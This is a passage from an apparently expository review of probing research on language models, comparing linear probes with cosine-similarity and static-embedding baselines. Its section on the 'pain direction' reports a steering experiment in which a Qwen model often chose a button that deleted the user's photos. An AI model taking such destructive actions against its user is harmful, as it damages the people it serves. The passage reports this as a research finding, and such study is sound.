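Anisotropy does not seem to explain the gap. The average cosine of random pairs was 0.62 for Qwen, 0.35 for Llama and 0.21 for Mistral, yet Mistral had the widest gap and Qwen the narrowest. Centring the vectors or removing up to 25 top principal components changed the AUC of the cosine kNN by less than 0.005. Straight-line distance gave results within 0.02 of those from cosine similarity. The gap appeared at all six layers, and for Llama the gain from the supervised subspace hardly changed when the researchers varied the probe's regularisation a hundredfold.

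Removing the top 25 components also weakens the topic explanation. The mean vectors of five topics differ along at most four directions, which were probably among those removed. If topics did make the neighbours misleading, their effect must be spread over more directions. That is possible, because 15 turns on five topics make 75 combinations, each with its own content.

Sun and colleagues do not report a cosine kNN on standardised vectors in all dimensions, although the probe received standardised vectors and Timkey and van Schijndel found standardising the most reliable correction. Some of the probe's lead could come from standardising alone.

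### The comparison with single sentences

Sun and colleagues ran the same measures on 1,000 sentences from SST-5, a collection of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. They compared the results with those for the personas' emotions, which also fall into five classes. This table gives the change in the AUC of the cosine kNN after projection onto the probe's directions:

| Data | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
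|---|---|---|---|
| Persona emotion, 9,000 states | +0.095 | +0.130 | +0.154 |
| Persona emotion, about 1,000 states | +0.081 | +0.046 | +0.077 |
| SST-5 sentiment, 1,000 sentences | −0.024 | +0.013 | −0.063 |

The paper concludes that the mismatch between cosine similarity and linear structure appears in dialogue but not in single sentences. But on SST-5, the single-sentence dataset, the probe still beat plain cosine kNN by 3 to 9 points. The gain from projecting onto the probe's directions did disappear, but that can also happen when those directions are poor. Each SST-5 probe had only 800 training sentences for thousands of dimensions, so its weights may have been noisy.

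Cutting the persona data to about 1,000 states reduced the gain by half for Mistral and by about two thirds for Qwen, so sample size matters. It cannot explain the whole gain, which remained positive for all three models.

A more important difference is that the 1,000 sentences are all distinct, while the 1,000 persona states come from only 30 personas, whose prompts appear in both training and test data. A probe can therefore predict a persona's emotion by learning which label goes with each persona, but it can't do this for a new sentence. The sentences also had no system prompt or earlier turns, and their classes form a scale from negative to positive. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

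Sentiment may also be unusually easy to predict from neighbours. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that the first principal component of the vectors for positive and negative adjectives in GPT-2 small had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the weights of a logistic regression for sentiment. If sentiment is already one of the largest sources of variation, a supervised projection adds little. However, these adjectives all filled the same slot in template sentences, so sentiment was bound to account for much of the variation between them.

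The persona data would allow a closer match, because Sun and colleagues organised the personas around a grid of five emotions and five subject areas. A researcher could train the emotion probe on personas from four subject areas and test it on the fifth, so that no persona appeared in both the training and test sets.

### The failed criteria

Sun and colleagues pre-registered several criteria before the analysis. The main one required the supervised subspace to beat both the full vectors and the principal components by at least 0.05 on personas but not on SST-5, and the results met it. Three others concerned stability over the conversation. The last two rows of this table use one set of directions fitted to all turns together.

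| Quantity that should stay stable | Allowed change | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the supervised subspace | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| AUC within the fixed subspace | 0.03 | 0.072 | about 0 | 0.060 |
| Share of squared length in the fixed subspace | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Llama failed the first criterion, and both Llama and Mistral failed the second. Sun and colleagues report these failures plainly, but some of the passes mean little. Llama's share of squared length was only about 0.04, so even a drop to zero would have stayed within the limit of 0.05.

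Qwen and Mistral passed the first criterion because their gain was close to zero throughout. At the first turn it was −0.005 for Qwen and −0.003 for Mistral, and by the fifteenth it had barely changed. The gains of 0.105 and 0.135 in the main results appear only when all the turns are pooled. This is probably because a single turn provides only 300 training states, ten per persona, which is very few for fitting 30 weight vectors.

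The second criterion was not met. Within the fixed subspace, the AUC fell from 0.942 at the first turn to 0.871 at the fifteenth for Llama, and from 0.734 to 0.675 for Mistral. So in these two models, the personas are easiest to identify at the first turn, when the model has received the persona prompt and one user message but has not yet written anything.

The decline is mild compared with what can happen to other properties, and the persona directions still worked at the last turn. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements a model represents as false early in a conversation can look true along the same direction a few turns later.

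### What the probe may be reading

The early peak would make sense if the probe were detecting traces of the persona prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer of the kind used here, for almost all parameter values, gives any two different inputs different last-token states. The state therefore identifies the whole prompt in principle, but the proof does not show that a linear probe can extract this information.

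Suppose a prompt describes a cheerful accountant. A probe could identify this persona from traces of the word *accountant*, whether or not the model was behaving like one. A representation of the character itself would also come from the prompt, so we would expect a high AUC in either case.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found a similar problem in an earlier study of dialogue. Chen and colleagues had trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from role-played conversations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg trained a classifier only on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, and it reached 0.92 to 0.98. When the classifier was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 on the three attributes with data from both models.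 Some of the cues were therefore specific to the model that wrote the text.

A text classifier with access to the whole input could identify all 30 personas perfectly by matching the system prompt, so no probe could outperform it. A text baseline that used only the model's replies would be more useful.

Sun and colleagues report an AUC of 0.500 with shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels item by item breaks every link between states of the same persona, so no method could beat chance on held-out conversations. This control checks the evaluation for errors, but it cannot show how much a probe gains by memorising either.

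*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses control tasks in which each word has the same random label in every sentence. On vectors from ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random one, so much of its accuracy could have come from memorising words.

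This control would change nothing for the 30 personas, because swapping their names consistently leaves the task the same. Telling the personas apart is already much like a control task, in which a probe can succeed by memorising one pattern for each prompt.

A real control is possible for emotion. A researcher could randomly assign the 30 personas to five groups of the same sizes as the emotion classes, then train a probe to predict the groups. If this probe scored as well as the emotion probe, the emotion scores would show only that the probe recognises individual personas. This may be the case, since the emotion AUCs of 0.976, 0.766 and 0.815 are only slightly above those for identifying the persona itself.

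### Held-out topics and reworded personas

Training on four topics and testing on the fifth would show whether the persona directions depend on the topic of conversation. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a probe that predicts which tasks a model prefers, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. On new topics, the correlation between predicted and measured preferences fell only from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

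They then removed the probe's direction from Gemma's states and trained a new probe on what was left. It did almost as well as the first on familiar topics, but its performance on new ones collapsed. So several directions can predict the same property within one set of topics even though only one of them generalises. Some of Sun and colleagues' ten directions could work only for particular pairings of persona and topic, and testing them on a held-out topic would show which ones.

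The effect on the neighbour baseline is harder to predict. The baseline would lose its closest matches, which share both persona and topic, but also the misleading neighbours that share only the topic. If losing the misleading neighbours mattered more, the gap would shrink.

Testing on a held-out topic leaves the persona prompt unchanged, so a probe could still be detecting the prompt's wording. A researcher could check this by describing each character in several ways, training the probe on some descriptions and testing it on the others. A probe that relied on particular words would fail this test, but there is some reason to expect success. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fits a mapping from a model's states under one instruction to its states under another, using Llama-3-8B and short stories. Except in the earliest layers, mappings fitted with paraphrases of the second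 instruction predicted the states under its original wording almost as well as mappings fitted with that wording.

Success with reworded prompts would show that the states encode what the prompt means, but not that the model is acting on it. To test whether it does, a researcher could delete the persona prompt and have the model read the finished conversation, so that any information about the persona had to come from the dialogue. Gilg and colleagues avoided the prompt in another way, by using versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a character trained into the weights. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted these characters' preferences better than the ordinary model's own preferences did.

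Sun and colleagues planned a related test that would record the states at the end of the system prompt, before any user message. They would run it only if the gain from the supervised subspace proved unstable over turns. Llama exceeded their limit for instability, but they state that the condition was not met, apparently because they saw no steady build-up over the conversation, and they never ran the test. It would still have been worth running, because if a probe trained on those early states could identify the personas throughout the conversations, most of its success could come from the prompt.

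### The four-measure checklist

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting all four measures together. Their results match the third pattern in this table, and the other readings follow from how the measures work.

| Pattern | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The cosine kNN is close to the probe | Overall similarity is enough to explain the probe's score |
| The probe leads, and both projections help the kNN | Irrelevant dimensions were adding noise to the cosines |
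| The probe leads, and only its own directions help | The property lies in directions that contribute little to overall similarity |
| The probe leads, and neither projection helps | The property needs more directions, or the probe's weights are too noisy |

A centroid baseline would be a useful fifth measure, because it avoids the ties and can average out the topic. All of these measures describe the geometry of the vectors, so none can distinguish a persona from the prompt that describes it. The distinction hardly matters for some purposes, such as finding conversations with a given persona among stored hidden states. Someone doing this should first project the hidden states onto supervised directions, if labelled examples of the personas are available.

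## Places, dates, pain and emotion: the same probe on static embeddings

Sun and colleagues compared two ways of reading the same vectors, while Barenholtz uses the same probe but replaces a transformer's activations with static embeddings. He tests four properties that other researchers had decoded from language models: the locations of places, the years in which people died, pain, and emotion. The probes recover a good part of the information about all four from static embeddings, so successful decoding is weaker evidence of an internal model of the world than it first seemed.

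### The map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for several kinds of dates, including the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. These are the R² scores on held-out names:

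| Model | World | United States | New York City | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 |

Small neural networks did barely better than the linear probes. The New York scores were the lowest, as Gurnee and Tegmark expected for such obscure places. They concluded that language models have the basic ingredients of a world model.

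They also raised the main objection themselves. Suppose the activations contain a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and nothing about where the countries are. A probe could still draw a good map by computing

predicted latitude = Σ over countries c of latitude(c) × \[1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0\]

This puts every place at the centre of its country. The geography comes from the probe's training labels, and the model contributes only which country each place is in.

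To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time during training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the 70B model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result. Similarity could too, because a probe trained without French places is still trained on Belgian and Spanish ones, and the vectors for French names are probably close to the vectors for those.

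### Word vectors and entity vectors

Garg compares probes of this kind with a baseline computed from the input text alone. Barenholtz instead averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on these averages, using the same split of the data.

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
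| fastText | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

(The vocabularies cover slightly different sets of names, so small differences between rows mean little.)

Averaged word vectors explain about half of the variance. Averaging Llama's own input embeddings over the whole name gave about the same result, with an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. Combining the tokens of a long name therefore doesn't fully explain the transformers' lead, and the rest must come from processing the name in context.

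Context can establish which entity a name refers to. An averaged vector for *Paris, Texas* mixes the associations of the French capital with those of the state. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which provides a separate static vector for each Wikipedia entity as well as ordinary word vectors. This table covers only the places and people that have an entity vector:

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
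|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama at predicting year of death. On places, they match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large. R² doesn't show this advantage of the transformer because it squares the errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can outweigh good precision everywhere else.

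The entity vectors also have two advantages over the transformers. Each vector is already matched to its entity, which a transformer has to infer from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz calls them an existence proof rather than a fair competitor. They show that fixed associations are enough for most of the score once the entity is known, but not whether Llama reaches its score in the same way.

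### What country and century labels would score

Barenholtz also quantified the objection about country features. Assigning every place the average coordinates of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A probe could therefore beat Llama-2-70B's 0.911 using only country labels that contain no geographic information. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though this discards all differences between places in the same country.

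The corresponding oracle for centuries scores 1.00 on year of death. Within centuries, no set of word vectors or activations ordered people much better than chance; the correlation between predicted and true years was at most 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage comes mostly from coarse sorting into countries and centuries.

For dates, the spread of the data nearly guarantees this conclusion. The death years span nearly 2,800 years, with a standard deviation of very roughly 450. Years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29, so 99.6% of the variance lies between centuries. Any sizeable gain in R² therefore has to come from differences between centuries, even if the vectors contain a perfectly continuous timeline.

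The weak order within centuries is no evidence against a timeline either. Suppose a representation places people on a continuous timeline with random errors that are equally large everywhere. If w is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the expected correlation within a group is

r = √(R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²))

We can calculate w from the published scores. It is 0.004 for centuries, 0.04 for latitude within countries and 0.03 for longitude. Barenholtz does not make this comparison.

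| Target and vectors | Expected r | Observed r |
|---|---|---|
| Year of death, GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Year of death, Pythia | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Year of death, Llama | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Latitude, GloVe | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Latitude, Pythia | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Latitude, Llama | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Longitude, Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The observed values for dates match those a blurred timeline would give. The values for places are clearly lower than a uniformly blurred map would give, which supports the explanation based on countries.

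But the ordinary probe also understates how much Llama's activations contain about position within a country. Differences within countries make up only 3–4% of the variance, so fitting them hardly improves the probe's training score. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country labels could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23. When Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama's activations contain regional geography, and most of it remains after removing what averaged word vectors can predict. This seems to be better evidence than the overall R² that Llama contains a different kind of information from static vectors, although entity vectors might account for more of the regional geography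 than averaged word vectors do.

### Held-out continents

Leaving out a whole continent is a stricter test than leaving out a country, because it also removes most of the country's neighbours. Every representation failed this test. Across five continents, Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the same places were split at random. A negative R² means that guessing the average location of the test places would have been more accurate. With the Americas missing from training, the median error in longitude was 152 degrees. The entity vectors scored higher than Llama on latitude (−0.03) but not on longitude (−0.68).

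These results are a good reason not to trust such a probe outside the regions it was trained on. They are less useful for deciding whether a map exists, because a linear probe can fail to extrapolate from a perfect map if the map is curved. Suppose positions along a route run from 0 to 180, and the vector for position θ is (cos θ, sin θ), with θ in degrees. A least-squares probe trained on positions from 0 to 90 is accurate to within 2 units there, but it predicts 88 at position 180. The probe makes this error even though the vectors contain the exact position of every point, because its weights were fitted to only the first half of the curve.

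Testing a probe on a period between those it was trained on is fairer than testing it on a period outside their range. Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods and left out one at a time. For those who died between 1600 and 1814, probes trained on the other four periods had a median error of 97 years with Llama and 183 with GloVe. Always predicting the average training year would probably miss by more than 300 years. If the vectors encoded only unordered century labels, the probe could not make such predictions, because it would have no training examples for the missing labels. The vectors must place these people between those who died earlier and later, perhaps because neighbouring periods share vocabulary. But the overall R² for the five periods was poor (0.19 for Llama and −0.11 for GloVe), since predicting the first and last periods requires extrapolation.

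### Ordinary words that track longitude

Barenholtz next looked for what the probe might be using in the static vectors, by computing the cosine similarity of 15,923 common words, excluding country names and similar terms, to every place name. Each word's similarities were then correlated with the places' coordinates. This step did not use a probe.

Places farther east have names closer to *learnt*, *organising* and *centred*, while those farther west have names closer to *ucla*, *purdue* and *anaheim*. British spelling correlates with longitude because texts about London and Delhi use it more than texts about Los Angeles do. The names of southern places are closer to *mozambican*, *australians* and *dengue*. Those of northern places are closer to words including *theorem* and *xerox*, which Barenholtz does not try to interpret. The strongest correlations are about 0.45, so a single word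 accounts for up to a fifth of the variance in a coordinate, and a probe can combine hundreds of such associations. These words had the most extreme correlations in a very large search, so individual examples deserve little weight.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, use cosine similarity more directly. They pair texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as early and late presidential speeches, add up the differences between the paired vectors, and rank other texts by their cosine similarity to the resulting direction. They report meaningful chronological and geographic orderings from commercial embedding models and present the method as requiring no trained probe. But choosing the earliest and latest texts uses the labels, so the method is essentially a difference-of-means probe with very few examples.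 The orderings may also have the same explanation as the map, since speeches from 1988 and 2019 differ in subject matter as well as date.

### How word counts produce a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why static vectors should contain timelines and maps at all. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that the vectors of models such as word2vec closely follow the largest components of a matrix M, whose entries are approximately

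M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. An entry is high when the two words occur together more often than they would by chance.

For words on a continuous scale, Karkada and colleagues assume that this association depends only on the distance between the two words, so M_ij = C(distance between i and j) for some function C. For example, January and March should be as strongly associated as June and August. They check this translation symmetry against real text and find that it describes months and years well.

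The components of such a matrix are waves along the scale, with later ones varying faster and having smaller amplitudes. For months, the two slowest waves form a circle. Years form an open curve, and places form waves across a map. A linear probe can recover a coordinate by adding waves, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line, and each additional wave sharpens the result. Because the slow waves are the largest, rough position should be easiest to recover, which fits the blurred maps from static vectors.

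In the idealised case, the link to cosine similarity is exact. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors equals M_ij, and every vector has the same length, so

cos(i, j) = C(distance between i and j) / C(0)

If C falls with distance, the nearest words by cosine similarity are also the nearest on the map, and a neighbour baseline would locate places too. But *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found an average rank correlation of only 0.21 between the cosine distances separating countries in language models and the real distances. Linear probes on the same models' vectors still produced recognisable maps. Countries also differ in language, wealth and much else, all of which affects the cosine, but a probe can give those differences little weight.

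Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between month names from their statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as *ski* and *beach*, are associated with a season, and those associations are enough to place December near January. Associations with *dengue* may similarly indicate a place's latitude.

The same geometry appears in the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings and do not address context. If the prompt makes clear that *May* is a month, for example, the word fits the circle of months better in later layers.

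This explanation can be taken to mean that a map in Llama needs no special explanation, since word counts already produce one. It can also be taken to mean that GloVe represents space too, only less precisely, because text reflects the geography of the world. The decoding results fit both conclusions. Barenholtz claims only that decoding accuracy cannot show whether language models have world models, not that they lack them.

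### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open-weight language models. They wrote sentences about five kinds of pain, from physical injury to humiliation, and five kinds of controls: fear, other negative emotions, bad events in the world, painless sensations and neutral statements. One version of the dataset uses fixed templates and the other uses natural language. The pain direction is the mean of the pain sentences minus the mean of the controls, after removing the main directions in which the controls vary.

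On held-out natural sentences, the direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model. Barenholtz applied the same method to averaged static vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. Tagliabue and colleagues report a similar range, 0.84 to 0.88, for four sets of static vectors in the third version of their paper. The best baseline based on keywords and other surface features reached 0.73, so static vectors capture much that those features miss.

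A direction that separates pain from the controls might respond to distress in general rather than to pain specifically. The first evidence against this was the low cosine similarity of 0.12 between the pain and fear directions. However, Tagliabue and colleagues included the fear sentences in the controls they subtracted from pain, which lowers the cosine whatever the model represents.

In a toy example of this effect, three coordinates stand for general distress, pain and fear. The mean vectors are (0, 0, 0) for neutral sentences, (1, 1, 0) for pain and (1, 0, 1) for fear. Relative to neutral, the cosine between pain and fear is 0.5. If half the controls for pain are neutral and half are about fear, the mean of the controls is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The pain direction then becomes (0.5, 1, −0.5), and its cosine with the fear direction falls to 0, even though the sentence vectors are the same.

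Tagliabue and colleagues recalculated the cosines with the same baseline for every direction, and Barenholtz repeated this with static vectors:

| Cosine with the pain direction | Original controls | Neutral baseline for all | Pooled controls for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, language models | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Fear, GloVe | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Fear, word2vec | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Negative emotion, language models | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
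| Negative emotion, GloVe | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

With a neutral baseline, the cosine between pain and fear includes the distress they share, while pooled controls remove most of it, so none of the columns gives their true similarity. Static vectors show nearly the same pattern, so these cosines are no evidence that a transformer separates pain from fear any better than GloVe does.

The language models do better on other tests. Their pain directions separate pain from intense positive experiences in every model, while static vectors reach an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. The average cosine between the directions from the two versions of the dataset is also higher in the language models, at 0.61 compared with 0.14 to 0.30 in static vectors.

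The language models and static vectors differ most on who is being hurt. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations, some with a user who insults or manipulates the model and some with a user who is suffering. On the language models' pain direction, conversations where the user mistreats the model scored 1.03 higher on a standardised scale than those where the user is suffering. With static vectors, the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. In the language models, fear and negative emotion scored higher when the user was suffering.

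Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote three kinds of hostile messages so that users aimed the same words at themselves. The pain score's rise above neutral conversations fell by about half, so the target matters as well as the wording. Averaged word vectors failed this test, as they were almost certain to, because they barely distinguish "You're an idiot" from "I'm an idiot". Word associations alone therefore can't explain the result, but a transformer could pass simply by tracking who is speaking to whom. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that the direction may track the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own.

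### Emotions in stories that avoid naming them

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. But leaving out the word *desperate* does not remove the words associated with it. In their example, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest.

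The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a replication set of stories covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with the same prompt. Barenholtz held out whole topics for testing. The label-word baseline needs no stories for training.

| Static vectors | AUC, label word | AUC, trained on stories | Accuracy, label word | Accuracy, trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
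| GloVe | 0.75 | 0.84 | 28% | 42% |
| word2vec | 0.78 | 0.87 | 33% | 48% |
| fastText | 0.80 | 0.88 | 31% | 51% |

The label words' improvement over chance is 75–80% of the trained directions' improvement on AUC, but only 54–62% on accuracy, where chance is about 8%, so they could fairly be called nearly as good only on AUC. Training on stories clearly helps, even with static vectors.

The ban on emotion words also seems to remove little of the information a probe can use. Barenholtz took a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions and deleted every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym. The AUC fell by only about 0.01, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

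Barenholtz doesn't report a score for Claude on the same stories, so the size of Claude's advantage is unknown. The results still weaken the argument that decoding without emotion words demonstrates an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested scenarios where a single quantity changes but the wording barely does. Averaged word vectors can't address those scenarios.

### Changing the activations

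Static vectors also can't help us judge experiments that change a model's activations and observe its behaviour. Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment on places with DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They adjusted the hidden states for a city's name so that a probe's predicted location moved closer to the true one or farther away. The models then became better or worse at naming the city's country, and GloVe scores could neither predict nor explain this change.

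The task limits what this result can establish. If the probe works by adding up country features, moving its prediction towards Tokyo strengthens the feature for Japan, and the model becomes more likely to answer "Japan". The same effect would therefore appear whether the model has a map or only a set of country labels. Asking which of two cities in the same country lies farther north would better distinguish these possibilities. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) raises a different objection, that true answers about geography are not the right measure of these models' success because they learned only to predict text.

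The pain direction strongly affects behaviour, at least in the models that Tagliabue and colleagues tested most closely. They added it to the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and offered the model two buttons. In 75% of trials, the model chose the button that deleted the user's photos over one that did nothing, compared with 13% for random directions of the same size and 0% without steering. When the alternative was a button that turned on a lamp, it chose to delete the photos in 83% of trials with the pain direction and 10% with the sadness direction.

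The direction affects the model's choices as well as sorting sentences, but its effects do not look much like pain. The steered model pressed a free pain-relief button less often than the unsteered one (56% against 86%). When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, so its choices may not reflect a preference. The effect also depends on a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times, they depended on which button came first.

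## Measuring what a probe adds beyond a baseline

The simplest way to measure what a probe adds is to subtract a baseline's score from the probe's, but this has several problems. The probe may still work best on items that resemble its training examples, or it may have memorised its labels. Even if the probe scores lower than the baseline, the vectors may contain information that the baseline lacks. A lead of 20 points also means much more over a baseline of 77 than over one of 50. Researchers have a separate method for each of these problems.

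### Similarity as a covariate

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether 25 language models separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They used 40 datasets from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Each dataset covers one kind of error. They trained a difference-of-means probe on each dataset and tested each probe on all 40, which gives 1,600 combinations per model. They took the vectors from the final layer, either at the word that reveals the error or at the sentence's final punctuation mark.

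A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 points. Li and Kim chose 5 points because probes on the word before the error, where there is nothing to detect, stayed within 3 points of the shuffled ones. At the end of the sentence, the share of combinations with a successful probe ranged from 8% for the smallest model to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B.

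Probes were more accurate when the training and test sets covered the same grammatical phenomenon, by about 14 points at the error and 7 at the end of the sentence. But sentences about one phenomenon also tend to share words and have similar lengths. Li and Kim therefore fitted a regression across all the combinations:

accuracy = a + b₁ · length + b₂ · overlap + b₃ · cosine + model effect + residual

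"Length" measures how much the distribution of sentence length differs between the two datasets, "overlap" is the percentage of distinct words they share, and "cosine" is the average cosine similarity between their sentence vectors. All three had significant but small effects. After the researchers removed those effects, accuracy remained well above that of the shuffled probes, and probes still transferred between phenomena.

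How much the adjusted accuracy shows depends on what zero means for each measure. If the measures are centred on their averages, removing their effects cannot change the average accuracy. Otherwise, the adjusted figure describes two datasets with the same sentence lengths, no words in common and a cosine of 0, and real pairs of English datasets may never come close to that. The same study includes a simpler and more convincing check, which left out every combination that trained and tested on the same phenomenon. This lowered the success rate by only 4 points at the error and 2 points at the end.

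The regression also doesn't compare the probe with cosine similarity as a readout. Li and Kim centred their vectors first. With equal classes and an overall mean of zero, μ₋ = −μ₊, so the difference of means is 2μ₊, and

sign(2μ₊ · x) = sign(cos(μ₊, x))

A centroid baseline with a cut-off of 0 would therefore give almost every sentence the same label as the paper's probe. The few differences would come from centring each token separately and training the probe on random samples. The results are still evidence that one direction detects many kinds of error, including in sentences unlike those it came from, but they give no evidence that fitted weights are needed to find that direction.

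A neighbour baseline would probably have done badly, because each training sentence has a nearly identical counterpart with the opposite label, so their votes would tend to cancel.

Li and Kim also tested explanations other than similarity. Language models usually give grammatical sentences a higher probability, so a probe might detect probability instead of grammar. To test this, they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. They found some overlap with other properties that make a sentence acceptable, such as plausibility. Grammar probes succeeded on 11% of the datasets for those properties, compared with 56% of the grammar datasets. Li and Kim conclude that the direction mixes grammaticality with general acceptability.

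### Analogies and distance in the text

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared cosine similarity with other methods on two tasks. One was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. The other was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". Each method ranked a list of candidates.

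The score is mean average precision. At each correct candidate in the ranking, one calculates the share of candidates up to that point that are correct, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Stories | Sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.324 | 0.889 |
| Linear model | 0.347 | 0.915 |
| Small network | 0.351 | 0.928 |
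| Distance between the phrases only | not tested | 0.984 |
| Embeddings and distance | not tested | 0.984 |

The linear model's inputs include the products of the two vectors' matching dimensions, as in the fairer design suggested earlier for word senses. Fitting the weights added 2 to 3 points.

On the sermons, the number of tokens between two phrases predicted parallelism better than any embedding-based method. Parallel phrases usually occur close together, while the wrong candidates came from anywhere else in the sermon. The model also read each sermon as a whole, so nearby phrases shared much of their context, which may have raised their cosine similarity. Without a distance baseline, a score of 0.928 would have looked like strong evidence that the model represents rhetorical structure.

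McGovern and colleagues also compared the texts using eight measures that involve no Llama vectors, including shared words, sequences of parts of speech, and the cosine similarity of embeddings from LaBSE, a separate sentence-embedding model. Most measures gave lower scores to unrelated sermon phrases than to parallel ones, while related and unrelated stories had similar scores. They present these results as distributions of scores, which are hard to compare with the probe results. Ranking the same candidates by LaBSE similarity would have given a direct baseline.

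The probes' scores on stories may not be above chance. When the researchers prompted the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model to rank stories, it scored 0.349, yet it put a correct story above an incorrect one only 49% of the time, which is about chance. If the probes' candidate lists contained a similar share of correct stories, guessing would explain their score of 0.35, rather than the weak encoding that McGovern and colleagues infer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82 when prompted, so the stories contain enough information for the task.

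### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang turn their control task, in which each word keeps one random part-of-speech tag out of 45, into a measure called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

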